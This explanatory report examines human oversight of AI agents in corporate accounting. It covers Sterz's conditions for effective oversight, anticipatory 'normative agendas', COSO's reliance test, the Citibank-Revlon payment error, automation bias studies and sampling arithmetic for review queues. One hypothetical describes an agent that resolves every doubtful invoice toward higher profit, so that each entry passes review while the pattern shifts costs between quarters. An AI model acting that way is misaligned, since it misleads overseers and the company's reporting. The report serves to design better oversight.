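| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation and of what each action would do | Sight of source documents, and an understanding of what approval will trigger |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it through | Time and attention |
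| Fitting intentions | The will to reduce the risk | No bonus tied to closing fast |

Causal power excludes what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores the person's objections by default. An unattractive option still counts, so a controller who can suspend the agent has causal power even if doing so will anger the finance chief. The power can also be indirect. An internal auditor who cannot edit the ledger can still change the outcome by reporting to an audit committee that acts on reports. This condition seems necessary, because a person without even indirect power can only watch.

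For oversight to work by more than luck, the controller has to know what the agent did with the invoice, what evidence it lacked and what will happen on approval. This knowledge can be imperfect, and it doesn't have to include how a language model works inside. Someone who rejected every tenth entry at random would stop a few errors without knowing anything about the entries, but would also stop many correct ones.

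A person can lack self-control for reasons other than character, such as a seizure, drugs, severe lack of sleep, or a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Self-control overlaps with knowledge, since an inattentive reviewer soon stops knowing what is in the entries. It should still be treated separately because the remedy is different. Access to more documents will not help a reviewer on the third late evening of a close. Sterz and colleagues list time pressure as a threat to both knowledge and power, because a hurried person may neither learn what is wrong nor manage to act.

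Fitting intentions is the most doubtful of the four conditions. A reviewer who dislikes the job and wants only to keep an accounting license can still block wrong entries. But that reviewer does intend to reduce the risk, so the condition holds if it concerns intentions rather than motives. It clearly matters when a finance chief wants an error to stay because it makes the quarter's profit look better.

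In accounting, the absence of a bonus for speed is only a proxy for good intentions, since some controllers with such a bonus are scrupulous and some without one are careless. It is still useful because a company can check a bonus plan but can't observe intentions directly. Most controllers also have a built-in conflict because they are responsible for both the accuracy and the speed of the close. The EU AI Act has little that corresponds to the condition of good intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops and job design theory, acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, though more satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

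Making reviewers accountable can make them more attentive, but it can also make them less willing to intervene. Sterz and colleagues suggest that reviewers who must file a report every time they override the system may let an output pass when they doubt it but cannot explain why. Many approval screens create a similar problem by requiring a form to reject an entry but only one click to accept it.

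### Whether the four are enough

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off the list because the other conditions already cover most of what it means, which is knowing what to do and being able to do it. They also keep the definition vague on purpose, since knowledge that is sufficient for one task may be insufficient for another. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and they leave open how much a given setting requires.

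That vagueness makes the "if and only if" definition hard to test. If a controller with authority, documents, time and good will still misses an error, a defender of the definition can always reply that the controller's knowledge was not sufficient. The conditions become a test only when the company says in advance what the person should catch, for example any misstatement of supplier debts above $250,000 before the quarter's accounts come out.

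A larger gap in the definition is that it describes the reviewer but not how entries are selected for review. A controller may meet all four conditions for every entry they review, while the agent posts most of the month's 20,000 entries without sending them to the controller. For a company, the four conditions are not enough unless somebody also decides which entries a person should see.

Companies also tend to split the conditions for effective oversight between people. A clerk may know that the agent is misreading invoices, while the finance chief has the power to suspend it, but neither can oversee it effectively alone. This can still work if the clerk's finding reliably reaches the finance chief in time. Someone has to meet all the conditions before the decision is made, but it matters less whether they met them all from the start.

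On this account, power, knowledge and self-control also make a person morally responsible. A controller who signs without them is not morally responsible for the error, even if still legally accountable for it. This definition of responsibility is not meant as a blueprint for law, which varies too much between fields and countries.

### Control over the system, set in advance

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave it a philosophical basis in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They observe that a person can be in the loop without being in control, for instance if their whole job is to press a button when a light goes on. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* makes the related point that adding a person to a system that works at a pace and scale far beyond human capabilities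 does not guarantee that the person has any effect.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions, both of which apply to the system and the people around it rather than to a single reviewer. Under the "tracking" condition, the system must respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant reasons of the people who design and deploy it. Under the "tracing" condition, every outcome must be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who understands what the system can do and is in a position to take responsibility for it.

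A company can test tracking, because a system tracks a reason only if it would behave differently when the reason changed. Suppose the agent holds every invoice that lacks a warehouse count, and the company then exempts deliveries under $500. If the agent still holds the small invoices, or begins to release large ones without a count, it is not tracking the policy. Tracing fails in a more familiar way, when the vendor understands the model, the systems team understands the threshold, and the controller understands the approval screen, but nobody understands the whole process an invoice goes through.

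Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present these conditions as necessary but do not claim they are sufficient. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, a literature review, counted 17 records that mention tracing and 12 that mention tracking, but found no consistent picture of which conditions are essential. In accounting, the two sets of conditions complement each other. The four conditions describe what a reviewer needs when checking a particular entry, while tracking and tracing can expose a fault that no single entry would reveal.

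Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that reviewing each of an agent's actions defeats the purpose of having one, while reviewing patterns afterward can come too late to prevent harm. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's email. It has a sound reason for declining each meeting, but over a week most of the people it turns away are students, whom the leader is committed to supervising.

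Suppose an automated agent processes 300 invoices of $4,000 each that could belong to either March or April, and it puts every one of them in April. Each choice is defensible, but together they move $1.2 million of costs out of the first quarter. A reviewer who opened any single invoice would find nothing wrong.

Their answer is to do part of the oversight before the agent starts, by writing what they call a normative agenda. It has four kinds of content, which for an invoice agent might look like this:

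- purposes: pay suppliers correctly and record costs in the right month, with accuracy ahead of speed;
- authorization boundaries: match and post invoices up to $20,000, but never change a supplier's bank details;
- considerations for cases the rules don't settle: look at when the goods arrived, and do not resolve doubts consistently in the direction that raises profit;
- escalation triggers: stop and ask if the warehouse count is missing, or if unclear invoices for the month exceed $100,000 in total.

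The agent then works within these terms, people inspect what it did, and they revise the agenda for the next round. In this example, the last trigger would have stopped the agent at the twenty-sixth unclear invoice. The paper treats the agenda as a complement to intervention, and the triggers determine when a person steps back in. Whoever sets the agenda must also answer for the results, even if they were not at fault, because they had the earlier opportunity to take precautions.

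This is probably the most useful idea in the philosophical literature for a company whose agent posts without prior approval, because it gives people something to control while they still have time to think. Baum and colleagues argue for it but do not test whether finance departments can write good agendas or whether agents keep to them. They acknowledge that if no available mechanism can make the agent respond to the agenda, the document only records an intention and provides no oversight.

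### What COSO means by reliance

Under COSO's working definition, reliance occurs when management depends on an AI system's output as part of the evidence that a control over financial reporting is well designed or works. For example, management relies on the AI if the system matches journal entries to supporting documents and management approves the posting using only that output. It is not reliance if the AI suggests matches but the person responsible for the control performs the match again, on all the items or a sample, and documents the review.

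COSO expects more proof when management relies on a system's output: a record of the prompt, configuration and model version, a clear reason for the company's sampling method, an account of how the company resolved exceptions, and enough retained evidence to support the control. The expectations can be lower when management does not rely on the output.

The test prevents a company from counting the same evidence twice. A manager who approves matches from the AI output alone adds no new information about whether they are right, so the company must show by other means that the matching works, for example by running the system on cases with known answers or comparing it with an independent model.

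The phrase "all or a sample" weakens the test. If the control owner repeats 25 of 400 matches, the other 375 still depend on the AI. The sample supports a conclusion about them only if the owner chose it sensibly and followed up any errors, so sampling is better described as partial reliance. The test also doesn't cover whether the reviewer can act on errors. An accountant can repeat every match, find ten errors and have no authority to stop the posting.

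KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) calls AI reliance an emerging topic and says COSO focuses on what a reliable state requires and does not prescribe how to reach it. It also stresses that COSO's document is guidance and does not update the 2013 framework. A company could therefore draw the line elsewhere, but it would need a reason that its auditor accepts.

### Four hundred entries in one click

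A controller selects 400 entries that the agent has matched and approves them all with one click. Whether this approval is meaningful oversight depends on what happened before it.

In the worse version, the controller glanced at the total, thought it looked normal, and clicked to approve the batch. The controller had the power to reject it and didn't want to let errors through, but knew almost nothing about the entries. In COSO's terms, approving the batch without reviewing it was reliance.

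In the better version, the controller first compared the batch with the warehouse's receipts, then opened the 20 largest entries and another 20 at random. One had the wrong quantity. The controller traced the error to a supplier's new invoice format, pulled every invoice in that format out of the batch, and approved the rest together. This is a reasonable review that relies partly on the system, provided the remaining entries carry little risk.

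The system's log may record the same click in both versions, so an auditor needs the controller's notes on the comparison, the sample and the error to tell the versions apart. Requiring 400 clicks would not help, because the controller could make them all without opening a document. The number of entries a person can properly examine in a day is a separate and severe limit.

### The reviewer who may not delay the close

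On the last day of the March close, an accountant finds that the agent has recorded $600,000 of deliveries twice. Company policy requires the books to close that evening regardless, and allows the accountant only to attach a comment.

The accountant has the facts, the attention and the right intentions, but whether they have any power depends on where their comment goes. If nobody reads it until the April close, after the first-quarter accounts have gone out, the comment was a pseudo-option. If the controller reads every comment before publication and can post a late adjustment, the accountant has indirect power over the published figures even though the closing date is fixed. Oversight can therefore be meaningful under a firm deadline for the books, but only if there is a route from a finding to the published accounts.

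Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, distinguish the person or institution that delegates authority to an agent from the operator who approves its actions or takes over. They warn that having a takeover button doesn't prove the operator has effective control. Here the finance chief delegates and the accountant operates, and the button the company has given the accountant may have no effect.

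Lack of choice may also affect how reviewers see their own role. In an experiment about a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than those who had one. This gives companies a reason to expect that reviewers whose findings never change anything will come to feel that the accounts are not their concern, although the experiment did not involve financial reporting or measure how many errors people caught.

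### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

On August 11, 2020, Citibank, which administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to pass on $7.8 million of interest to Revlon's lenders. As Dickinson Law explains in *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022), the bank's software, Flexcube, required staff to enter the transaction as though Revlon were repaying the loan in full. Staff then had to direct the principal to an internal "wash account" so that it would stay in the bank.

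Citibank's "six-eye" review required three people to approve such a transaction. According to the federal trial court's 2021 opinion, one person entered the payment, another checked it, and a senior manager gave final approval. To keep the principal inside the bank, staff had to enter the wash account in three fields. They entered it in only one, and all three people believed that was enough. Flexcube displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but it did not give the amount.

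Citibank sent the lenders about $894 million of its own money, according to a summary of the appeal ruling from the legal research service Midpage (2022). The bank noticed the next day, sent recall notices and got back about $385 million. The trial court ruled that the remaining lenders could keep roughly $500 million, but an appeals court overturned the ruling in September 2022.

Each of the three people had the power to stop the payment, and nothing in the court's account suggests that they wanted it to go out or were too exhausted to act. The condition that failed was knowledge, because they did not know that the software was about to do something other than what they intended. Citibank's own instructions explained that all three fields were necessary, but the reviewers still did not know this, so giving people access to a manual is not enough to meet the condition.

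A fourth approver with the same mistaken belief would have approved the payment too. A screen showing $894 million about to leave the bank, beside the expected $7.8 million, would have given any approver a good chance of catching the error. Flexcube was ordinary software that carried out its instructions exactly. With an agent, the approver would also need to know how the agent had interpreted its instructions.

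The reviewers' power also ended when the money left. Citibank could then only ask the lenders to return it and sue those who refused, so reviewers need to check a payment before the money moves. An accountant can reverse a wrong journal entry the next day, so checking it after posting may be early enough, provided nobody has yet paid or published anything based on it.

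## Whether reviewers notice errors: trust, distrust and attention

Citibank's approvers missed an $894 million mistake because they misunderstood the software. Reviewers who understand the software can still miss an error because they trust the output too readily or have stopped paying attention. The same reviewers may also reject a correct output because a computer produced it.

### One controller, one afternoon

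Automation bias is the tendency to favor an automated output. The term also covers missing what the system failed to flag. Complacency means watching a system less closely than its error rate warrants, usually because it has worked well so far. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to give advice less weight when it comes from a computer than when the same advice comes from a person.

One controller can show complacency, automation bias and algorithm aversion in the same afternoon. Out of complacency, the controller has not opened the report on the agent's postings for three weeks, because it has never shown a problem. The controller then reviews 60 entries that the agent referred because its confidence was low, and shows automation bias by accepting the suggested account for every one, although two of the "packaging" invoices are for a machine. Finally, the controller reads the agent's draft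 estimate of unpaid debts, which raises the loss rate on the oldest debts from 40 to 60 percent, and puts the rate back to 40 after the head of sales says those customers always pay in the end. This is algorithm aversion if the controller would have accepted the higher rate from a human analyst with the same evidence.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of studies in aviation, medicine and the military, summarized in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), concluded that complacency and automation bias both have to do with how people divide their attention. People were especially likely to skip their own checks when their mental load was heavy, as it is for most accountants during the close. Aversion depends more on whether the reviewer has another opinion to believe, such as a colleague's, a client's or their own. A tired controller with no other opinion at hand will tend to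 accept the agent's answer, but may drop it as soon as a persuasive person disagrees.

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) defines in the usual way. An error of commission is following incorrect advice, as the controller did with the machine invoices. An error of omission is missing a problem the system did not flag, such as a duplicate invoice the agent posted with 97 percent confidence.

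If a company's agent automatically posts every entry above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to the controller for approval, errors of commission mostly happen below the threshold and errors of omission above it. A better approval screen can help only with errors of commission, because entries above the threshold never appear on it. Omissions also occur in documents that people read. For example, every sentence in the agent's paragraph on bad debts may be accurate, but the paragraph may leave out that the largest customer has just lost its main contract.

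### Auditors who discounted the machine

The best-known experiment on auditors found too little trust, whereas regulators worry mainly about too much. *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) tested whether auditors treat evidence differently when it comes from their firm's AI system. The working-paper version, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the experiment in detail. The participants were 170 audit seniors from the four largest accounting firms, who had about four years' experience on average. Each played the auditor of an imaginary bank that had estimated its losses on loans. Evidence from the auditor's own firm suggested that the bank's estimate was too low and overstated earnings by $28 million.

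Everyone read the same evidence, but some learned that it came from the firm's human valuation specialists and others that it came from its AI system. The researchers also varied how the bank's managers had valued the property behind the loans. In one version, loan officers used their judgment and a mixture of methods. In the other, managers applied market data in a uniform way, which looked more objective, although they had picked the two most aggressive of three price indices. The auditors then proposed a correction to the bank's figure. These were the averages:

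| Source of the audit firm's evidence | Bank relied on loan officers' judgment | Bank applied market data uniformly |
|---|---|---|
| Human specialists | $22.1 million | $19.8 million |
| AI system | $19.9 million | $11.2 million |

When the bank's method looked orderly, auditors who received opposing evidence from human specialists proposed correcting about 71 percent of the $28 million, while those who received it from the AI system proposed correcting 40 percent. Distrust of the AI therefore favored the client. Auditors thought more highly of the managers' evidence when the method was orderly, whether the opposing evidence came from specialists or the AI, but this led them to propose smaller corrections only when it came from the AI.

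The result is less solid than its fame suggests. The researchers excluded 29 people who could not correctly answer questions about what they had read. When all 199 participants were included, the combined effect of the AI source and the orderly method was no longer statistically significant. Only 4 percent of the participants had worked with AI on an audit. Auditors in 2026 use it far more and may not discount it by the same amount.

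One explanation for aversion, which the working paper takes from earlier psychology, is that people expect computers to be perfect and so judge a computer's visible mistake more harshly than a person's. If so, a reviewer made complacent by a long run of good output could come to distrust the system after one embarrassing error.

Two newer experiments point to a different motive. Gies Business (2026) describes how some auditors wrote about their strongest professional skills and others about their weakest, just before working on an audit case in which some of the information relied heavily on AI. According to the researchers' own account for the Illinois CPA Society (2026), auditors who had written about their weaknesses discounted the advice and thought the specialist behind it less competent, although the specialist's qualifications and conclusions were the same for everyone. Those who had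 written about their strengths did not discount it, and in the second experiment they gave the AI-based advice more weight than a neutral group did. The researchers suspect that what looks like aversion may be self-protection by people who feel that their expertise is losing its value.

### Executives who did not

Financial executives reacted quite differently. In *How do financial executives respond to the use of artificial intelligence* (2024), Estep, Griffith and MacKenzie asked them to decide how far to reduce the recorded value of a patent after the auditor proposed a lower figure. According to the Wisconsin School of Business' *Are Financial Managers Ready to Act on AI Audit Data?* (2026), 115 executives took part, and 62 percent were chief executives, finance chiefs or controllers. The researchers told each one whether the imaginary company valued its patents with AI or with human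 specialists, and whether the auditor had used AI.

When the company used AI, executives moved nearly 20 percent closer to the auditor's figure if the auditor had used AI too, a difference of $1,045,391 in the patent's value. When the company did not use AI, whether the auditor used it made no difference to the adjustment. Goizueta Business School's *The Use of AI in Financial Reporting* attributes the effect to perceived accuracy, explaining that executives took their own company's use of AI as a sign that it was an acceptable way to work, and so judged the auditor's AI-based figure more accurate.

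This was a good outcome in one respect, since managers usually prefer a higher value and here accepted a lower one. But the experiment measured how far executives moved toward the auditor's number, so it cannot show whether they would have spotted a bad one. Their trust rose because of a fact about the company that was not evidence of this particular valuation's quality. Similarly, a finance department that has just adopted an agent may become less critical of every other AI output it receives.

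The two experiments are compatible. The auditors were weighing a machine against a client with an orderly method, and hardly any had used AI on an audit. The executives were deciding whether to accept an expert's correction in a company where using AI might already be normal. Neither group had a general level of trust in AI that an employer could measure once and rely on.

### A warning from somebody else's tool

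A reviewer may do nothing even when a system correctly flags a problem. Li, Gold, Brazel and Leiby studied this with 173 audit practitioners, according to AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*. All of them saw the result of a data test in which a company's sales mostly agreed with its other figures and with industry trends, but one part did not, which raised the possibility of fraud. Some were asked to imagine that they had developed the test themselves, and others that they had inherited it from a colleague.

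Of those who had "developed" the test, 54 percent said that more work was needed and took the matter to their boss or the company's management, compared with 26 percent of those who had inherited it. Almost half of the supposed developers therefore did not escalate the warning. The test was ordinary data analysis and involved no language model, but the difference between the groups matters for AI because nearly everyone who reviews an agent has inherited it from a vendor or the systems team.

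### Generative AI in everyday bookkeeping

Choi and Xie (2025), in *Human + AI in Accounting*, surveyed 277 accountants and analyzed hundreds of thousands of real transactions from 79 small and midsize firms, all using one company's AI-based accounting software. Accountants who used AI supported 55 percent more clients a week than those who did not, according to *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), an economist's blog post that quotes the paper at length. Extensive users spent about 3.5 fewer hours a week on data entry. AI users also closed the month's books 7.5 days sooner, about 14 days after month-end instead of nearly 22.

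The researchers also found that AI users kept better records, with ledgers that were 12 percent more detailed, measured by the number of different accounts in use. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* (Murray, 2025) gives the example of splitting payroll into bonuses, benefits and meals. Investors and managers learn more from a more detailed ledger, provided the entries are in the right accounts. But the measure would also rise if software mistakenly spread one supplier's invoices over five accounts.

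The software attached confidence scores to its suggestions. Experienced accountants were more likely to step in when the score was low. Murray reports that junior staff more often accepted the output even when the software had marked it as uncertain. CFO Dive quotes the researchers as saying that less experienced accountants may also underuse good suggestions. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that accountants in general tended to follow the AI even on uncertain transactions for which it suggested diverging categories.

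Accountants with one standard deviation more experience also used AI 6 percent more for sorting transactions into accounts and 3 percent less for accruals, which are costs that a company has incurred but not yet been billed for. A careful controller would want roughly this division, because a transaction's category is easier to check against a document than an accrual is.

This part of the study is observational, so the researchers did not decide who would use AI. It can show that, with real clients and real deadlines, AI users close sooner and seniors intervene more at low scores, but not that AI caused the difference. Firms that adopt new software early may already have tidier records, better managers or easier clients. A faster close could even mean less checking. Choi and Xie acknowledge in their trial registration that firms chose whether to use AI. To address part of that problem, they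 planned an experiment assigning 50 accountants to use AI and 50 to work without it. In a pilot, accountants randomly assigned AI assistance categorized transactions faster and more accurately.

Auditors had similar gains in an experiment on fraud risks. CPA Practice Advisor's *Auditors Once Feared AI Would Take Their Jobs* reports that novices with generative AI identified more relevant risks than experienced auditors without it, and that experienced auditors with AI did best.

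Results like these measure how well a person and a tool perform together, which can hide a complete failure of review. Suppose the software categorizes 97 of 100 transactions correctly and an unaided accountant categorizes 90 correctly. An accountant who accepts every suggestion will score 97 but catch none of the software's three errors. To measure oversight, a study has to count how many wrong suggestions people corrected and how many right ones they wrongly changed. The published experiments on accountants provide much less evidence on this than on speed and overall accuracy.

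### What warnings and training can do

Accountants already know that AI makes mistakes. Scottish Financial Review's *Gen AI will make mistakes, say 72% of accountants* (2026) reports that 72 percent of accounting professionals in research for the Institute of Chartered Accountants of Scotland feared that generative AI could produce errors or wrong decisions. In Choi and Xie's survey, 62 percent were worried about errors, yet their field data show that accountants tended to follow the software when its confidence was low. Executives can also trust AI while knowing that it makes mistakes. Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* covers a survey in which 26 percent also said that AI errors had reached the board or people outside the company.

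A general warning is easy to give, but there is little reason to expect it to help much, because it doesn't show the reviewer where to look. With a notice that the agent misreads quantities on one supplier's new invoices, the controller would know which 30 entries to open. The FRC recommends teaching staff about a tool's known faults in this way, such as sounding confident when it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise lists accurate expectations of a system's performance among possible remedies for automation bias. Neither source gives a measured effect for accountants.

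One of the few available figures comes from the inherited data test. Among auditors who inherited the test, 34 percent followed up its warning when they also received a detailed memo on how their colleague had developed it, against 26 percent without the memo. The memo takes little effort, since somebody writes it once and every later user can read it, but its benefit is uncertain. If the groups were about equal in size, the difference amounts to roughly five people. Even with the memo, the follow-up rate was far below the 54 percent among auditors who had a test of their own.

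Confidence exercises like the one at Illinois are also cheap, but they address only aversion. The advice in those experiments was good, so giving it more weight helped. A reviewer who already accepts too much advice would need to give it less weight.

### Deciding before looking

Reviewers can also form their own view before they see the system's answer. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, because it makes people think when they would otherwise just agree. *Trusting the Tool* notes that it has reduced over-reliance in experiments outside accounting. The FRC suggests that auditors might list a company's main risks themselves and then compare their list with the AI's. This is one of the few remedies that can catch omissions, because the comparison can reveal risks that the auditor listed and the AI missed.

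The controller could record a loss rate for the oldest unpaid debts before opening the agent's draft estimate. If the controller records 50 percent and the agent proposes 40, the estimates differ by $50,000 on debts of $500,000, and somebody has to explain why. This takes perhaps an hour a month. Doing the same for thousands of referred invoices would use up most of the time the agent saved.

Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, propose a procedure that begins with an independent human estimate, though they have not yet tested it on accountants. They warn that a mistaken first estimate can itself become an anchor. A controller who has committed to an estimate of 50 percent may defend it against better evidence. The paper treats automation bias and aversion as opposing dangers, so a checkpoint meant to reduce one may encourage the other.

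This remedy therefore suits a few large judgments, where an independent view justifies an hour of work and the reviewer knows enough to form one. A junior reviewer who has never estimated a loss rate can only guess before seeing the system's figure.

### Confidence scores and reasons for accepting

Confidence scores take a reviewer almost no time to read and direct attention to the entries most likely to be wrong. Choi and Xie's findings suggest that the benefit depends on who reads them. The seniors treated a low score as a reason to investigate, but many juniors did not, so a company that sends its low-confidence entries to junior staff may gain very little. Scores also don't help reviewers catch errors the system made with high confidence. They may even make reviewers more likely to miss those errors by drawing attention to the uncertain entries.

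Feedback from reviewers can also make the confidence scores less reliable. Accounting Today's *AI in accounting* describes a firm whose cash-flow tool learns from its users. If a person leaves a low-confidence entry unchanged, the tool counts this as confirmation and raises the scores of similar entries. It does so even if the person was distracted and skipped the entry. An error that a reviewer misses in March could therefore raise the score of the same error in April, until the score passes the threshold and nobody reviews the entry. Companies can avoid this by training the system only on entries that a reviewer has actively confirmed.

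The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, and also when they had a more favorable view of AI. Approval screens that require a form only for rejections create the same problem, because rejecting takes more work than approving.

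A company could make rejecting advice as easy as accepting it, or ask for a reason in both cases. Huang and colleagues favor a signed explanation of which advice the accountant accepted and which they rejected. Nobody has measured how this affects error detection in a finance department. Writing reasons for 1,000 acceptances a month would take more than 16 hours at one minute each.

Much of that time might be wasted, because people under pressure look for the quickest acceptable reason. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers who oversee coding agents, most of them at Microsoft. Some treated passing an automated test as a guarantee that the code was correct. An accountant could similarly write "agrees to purchase order" 1,000 times, even though this is true of many wrong entries. Huang and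 colleagues caution that compulsory verification can become ceremonial. Requiring a reason and its supporting document only for large or unusual items would take less time and be harder to fake.

In a 2024 experiment, researchers added "speed bumps" of different strengths to a tool that drafts text, to make people review its output more carefully. Fortune (2024) reports that people gave similar answers about whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for, whichever version they used. This is another reason for a company testing its own speed bumps to count the errors people catch rather than rely on what reviewers say.

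### Juniors who never prepare what they will review

Every remedy so far assumes that the reviewer would recognize an error on seeing it. Accountants have traditionally learned to recognize errors by preparing the work themselves. A person who has matched a few thousand invoices knows what a duplicate looks like and which suppliers tend to bill for goods they have not sent. If the agent does the matching, future controllers may have to review work they have never done.

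Experienced people may lose a skill they no longer practice, and new people may never acquire it. Some evidence from medicine supports the first concern. After endoscopists began using AI during colonoscopies, they found abnormalities at a lower rate when they worked without it, according to a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* that Rogelberg (2025) covered. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and could only speculate that overreliance on AI was part of the cause. Endoscopists search visually and under time pressure, so the result may not apply to a controller who has a week to check an invoice.

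Most of what has been written about accountants is prediction. Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, expect that handing a task to generative AI will make auditors less motivated and worsen their judgment on the next task. They propose two experiments in which auditors either evaluate a bank's loan losses themselves or prompt an AI to do it, but they report no results. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) go further in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper that draws on research in other fields. They argue that oversight "degrades the overseer" because long use of automation weakens the skills and attention that the job requires.

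Practitioners hold similar views. In a poll by the software company Caseware, 88 percent of auditors saw at least some risk that AI would undermine professional judgment, according to Accounting Today's *Auditors worry AI undermines professional judgment, trust*. They may fear losing some of the ways they develop that judgment. According to early findings in the University of Manchester's *Helping accountants use generative AI responsibly and effectively*, these include contact with clients, fieldwork and mentoring, as well as technical analysis.

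*How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?* (2025) found that audit offices which adopted AI increased employment by 4.3 percent on average, so junior jobs need not disappear, contrary to the bleakest forecasts. But we can't tell from this whether the people in those jobs still learn to find errors. We can't tell from the success of novices in the fraud-risk experiment either, because they had the tool throughout. Juniors who perform better with AI this year may still be worse at reviewing its output in five years.

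Before the answer is known, a company can have each junior prepare some reconciliations and estimates without the agent, then compare the results with the agent's. This takes up hours that the agent was supposed to save, and nobody yet knows how many are enough. The seniors in Choi and Xie's study, who stepped in when the software was unsure, had mostly learned accounting before generative AI existed.

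## How volume, rarity and speed limit review

Reviewers who know what a wrong entry looks like still have to open an entry to tell whether it is wrong. If an agent handles 20,000 entries a month, most finance teams can't open them all, so they have to choose which ones to review.

### A month of review in numbers

The rates in this example are assumptions, and a company would have to measure its own. Of the agent's 20,000 entries, 100 (0.5 percent) are wrong. Checking one entry against its documents takes three minutes, so a full review takes 1,000 hours. To finish within a five-day close, the company would need 25 people working eight hours a day. If they catch 70 percent of the errors, 30 remain.

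Few companies would pay for that, since they bought the agent to save time. Suppose the company instead has a person review only the 1,000 entries with the lowest confidence scores. This takes 50 hours, and these entries contain 60 of the 100 errors. The reviewer catches 42 and misses 18. The other 40 errors are in entries with higher scores, which go into the ledger without review, so 58 errors remain.

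This is a good use of 50 hours because the reviewer finds an error every 1.2 hours. Reviewing the other 19,000 entries would take 950 hours and uncover 28 more errors, or one every 34 hours. A random sample of 1,000 entries would contain about five errors, and the reviewer would catch three or four.

The reconciliation agent in COSO's example uses the same routing, and COSO wants each queued item to arrive with enough context for a person to review it. That context affects how long the review takes as well as its quality. If the reviewer had to search for each delivery record and needed ten minutes per entry, the same queue would take 167 hours.

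### Which number matters most

The same arithmetic works for any company:

errors left = N × e × (1 − c × d)

An agent that handles N entries with an error rate of e makes N × e errors. A share c of those errors reaches a person, who catches a share d of them. In the example, the number of errors not caught is 20,000 × 0.005 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.7) = 58. Reviewing n entries at t minutes each takes n × t ÷ 60 hours.

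| Change to the example | Errors left |
|---|---|
| None | 58 |
| The reviewer catches 80% of errors in the queue instead of 70% | 52 |
| The queue contains 70 of the 100 errors instead of 60 | 51 |
| The reviewer catches every error in the queue | 40 |
| The queue contains every error | 30 |
| The agent makes half as many errors | 29 |

The agent's error rate matters most here, because halving it halves the errors left if nothing else changes. In human review, c (the share of errors that reach the queue) matters more in this example than d (the share of those that reviewers catch). Even a perfect reviewer would leave 40 errors, because those entries never reach the queue. An extra percentage point of c removes 0.7 errors, and an extra point of d removes 0.6. At a company where 90 percent of errors reached the queue and reviewers caught half of them, an extra point of d would remove more.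 In general, adding a point to the lower of the two removes more errors.

Hurrying the reviewer is a poor way to raise c. In the same 50 hours, the reviewer could spend one minute on each of 3,000 entries. If that raised c to 75 percent but lowered d to 40 percent, the reviewer would catch 30 errors instead of 42.

### What a clean sample proves

In practice, the company doesn't know that 40 errors got through above the threshold. It can estimate the error rate there by reviewing a random sample of those 19,000 entries.

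Suppose the true error rate is 1 percent. The chance that one random entry is correct is 0.99, and the chance that n random entries are all correct is 0.99ⁿ. The company wants a sample so large that, if the error rate really were 1 percent or more, a clean result would occur at most 5 percent of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1, so the company needs 299 entries. To rule out an error rate of 5 percent, it needs 59, because ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 = 58.4. Dividing 3 by the error rate gives a quick approximation, here 300 and 60. The size of the ledger hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it.

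A reviewer who opens 299 random entries and finds no errors can conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that the error rate is below 1 percent. The review takes about 15 hours. The company can use the same calculation to size the sample that COSO calls for after any change to the posting threshold.

The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because an error rate just below 1 percent still allows nearly 190 wrong entries among 19,000. In the example, the true error rate among entries above the threshold is about 0.2 percent, so more than half of all samples of 299 would contain no errors. Sampling also does little to correct the ledger, since 299 random entries would contain, on average, fewer than one of the 40 errors.

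The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognizes every error in the sample. A reviewer who catches only 70 percent of errors has to check 427 entries without finding one to reach the same conclusion. If the company wants to tolerate one error in the sample, it has to plan for 473 entries from the start, even with a perfect reviewer.

### One large error, or one mistake made 3,000 times

An error rate counts a $12 mistake and a $3 million mistake as one error each. If a single $3 million entry is the only serious error among the 19,000, a random sample of 299 has a 1.6 percent chance of including it.

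Auditors often deal with this by sampling dollars instead of entries. Every recorded dollar has the same chance of selection, and the auditor examines the entry containing each selected dollar, so larger entries are more likely to be examined. If the month's entries total $60 million and the company wants to detect overstatements totaling $2.5 million, about 4.2 percent of the value, the earlier formula gives a sample of only 71. But the method is poor at detecting understatements. A $12,000 invoice that the agent recorded as $12 has almost no chance of selection, and an invoice it never recorded has none.

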